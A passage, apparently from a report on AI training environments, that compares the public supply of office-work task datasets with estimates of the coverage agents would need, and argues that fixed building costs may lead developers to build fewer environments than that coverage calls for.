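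Office work has far fewer tasks, though more than it had a year or two ago. Besides Tencent's 16,665 assignments, *Work Agents* mentions WorkBorne, a dataset of 7,882 task environments made from 1,061 collections of work files. If each collection counts as a setting, WorkBorne has more settings than the middle estimate calls for. But a folder of files can simulate only some kinds of work, such as preparing a report, and not work that depends on a payroll system rejecting a payment or a manager approving a new one. The collections could also come from a small number of occupations.

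The same supply looks very different when measured against Mechanize's 10,000 years. If the tasks in Prime Intellect's collection took a person an hour each on average, which is a guess, they would add up to about 42 years of work around the clock, less than half a percent of Mechanize's figure.

Public collections also leave out the environments that labs keep private. Barber and Denain describe a market that is mostly closed to the public, in which labs sometimes pay four to five times as much for exclusive use and increasingly build environments in-house. The private stock may therefore be much larger than the public one, and it probably includes more office software. Private environments have quality problems too. A researcher at one lab told Barber and Denain that many of the cloned websites on offer are too buggy to be useful.

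### Fewer environments than coverage requires

An estimate of what coverage would take is also not a forecast of what developers will build. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, model automation in which each task has a fixed cost, such as training or fine-tuning a model, before AI can do it. Only firms and tasks with a large volume of work can spread this cost. Applying the model to computer vision, they find that scale accounts for about 63% of the differences between tasks in AI's advantage over workers.

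Building an environment is a fixed cost of the same kind. A simulated office for agricultural engineers might take as much effort as one for financial managers, but only 1,480 Americans work as agricultural engineers. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink likewise note that the effect of training on jobs depends partly on whether the wages saved would cover the cost of the environment. Developers may therefore build far fewer than 847 settings even if they know how to build them all. More settings become worth building because an AI lab, unlike a single firm, can spread the cost over customers in many countries, and because using language models to write environments lowers the cost.
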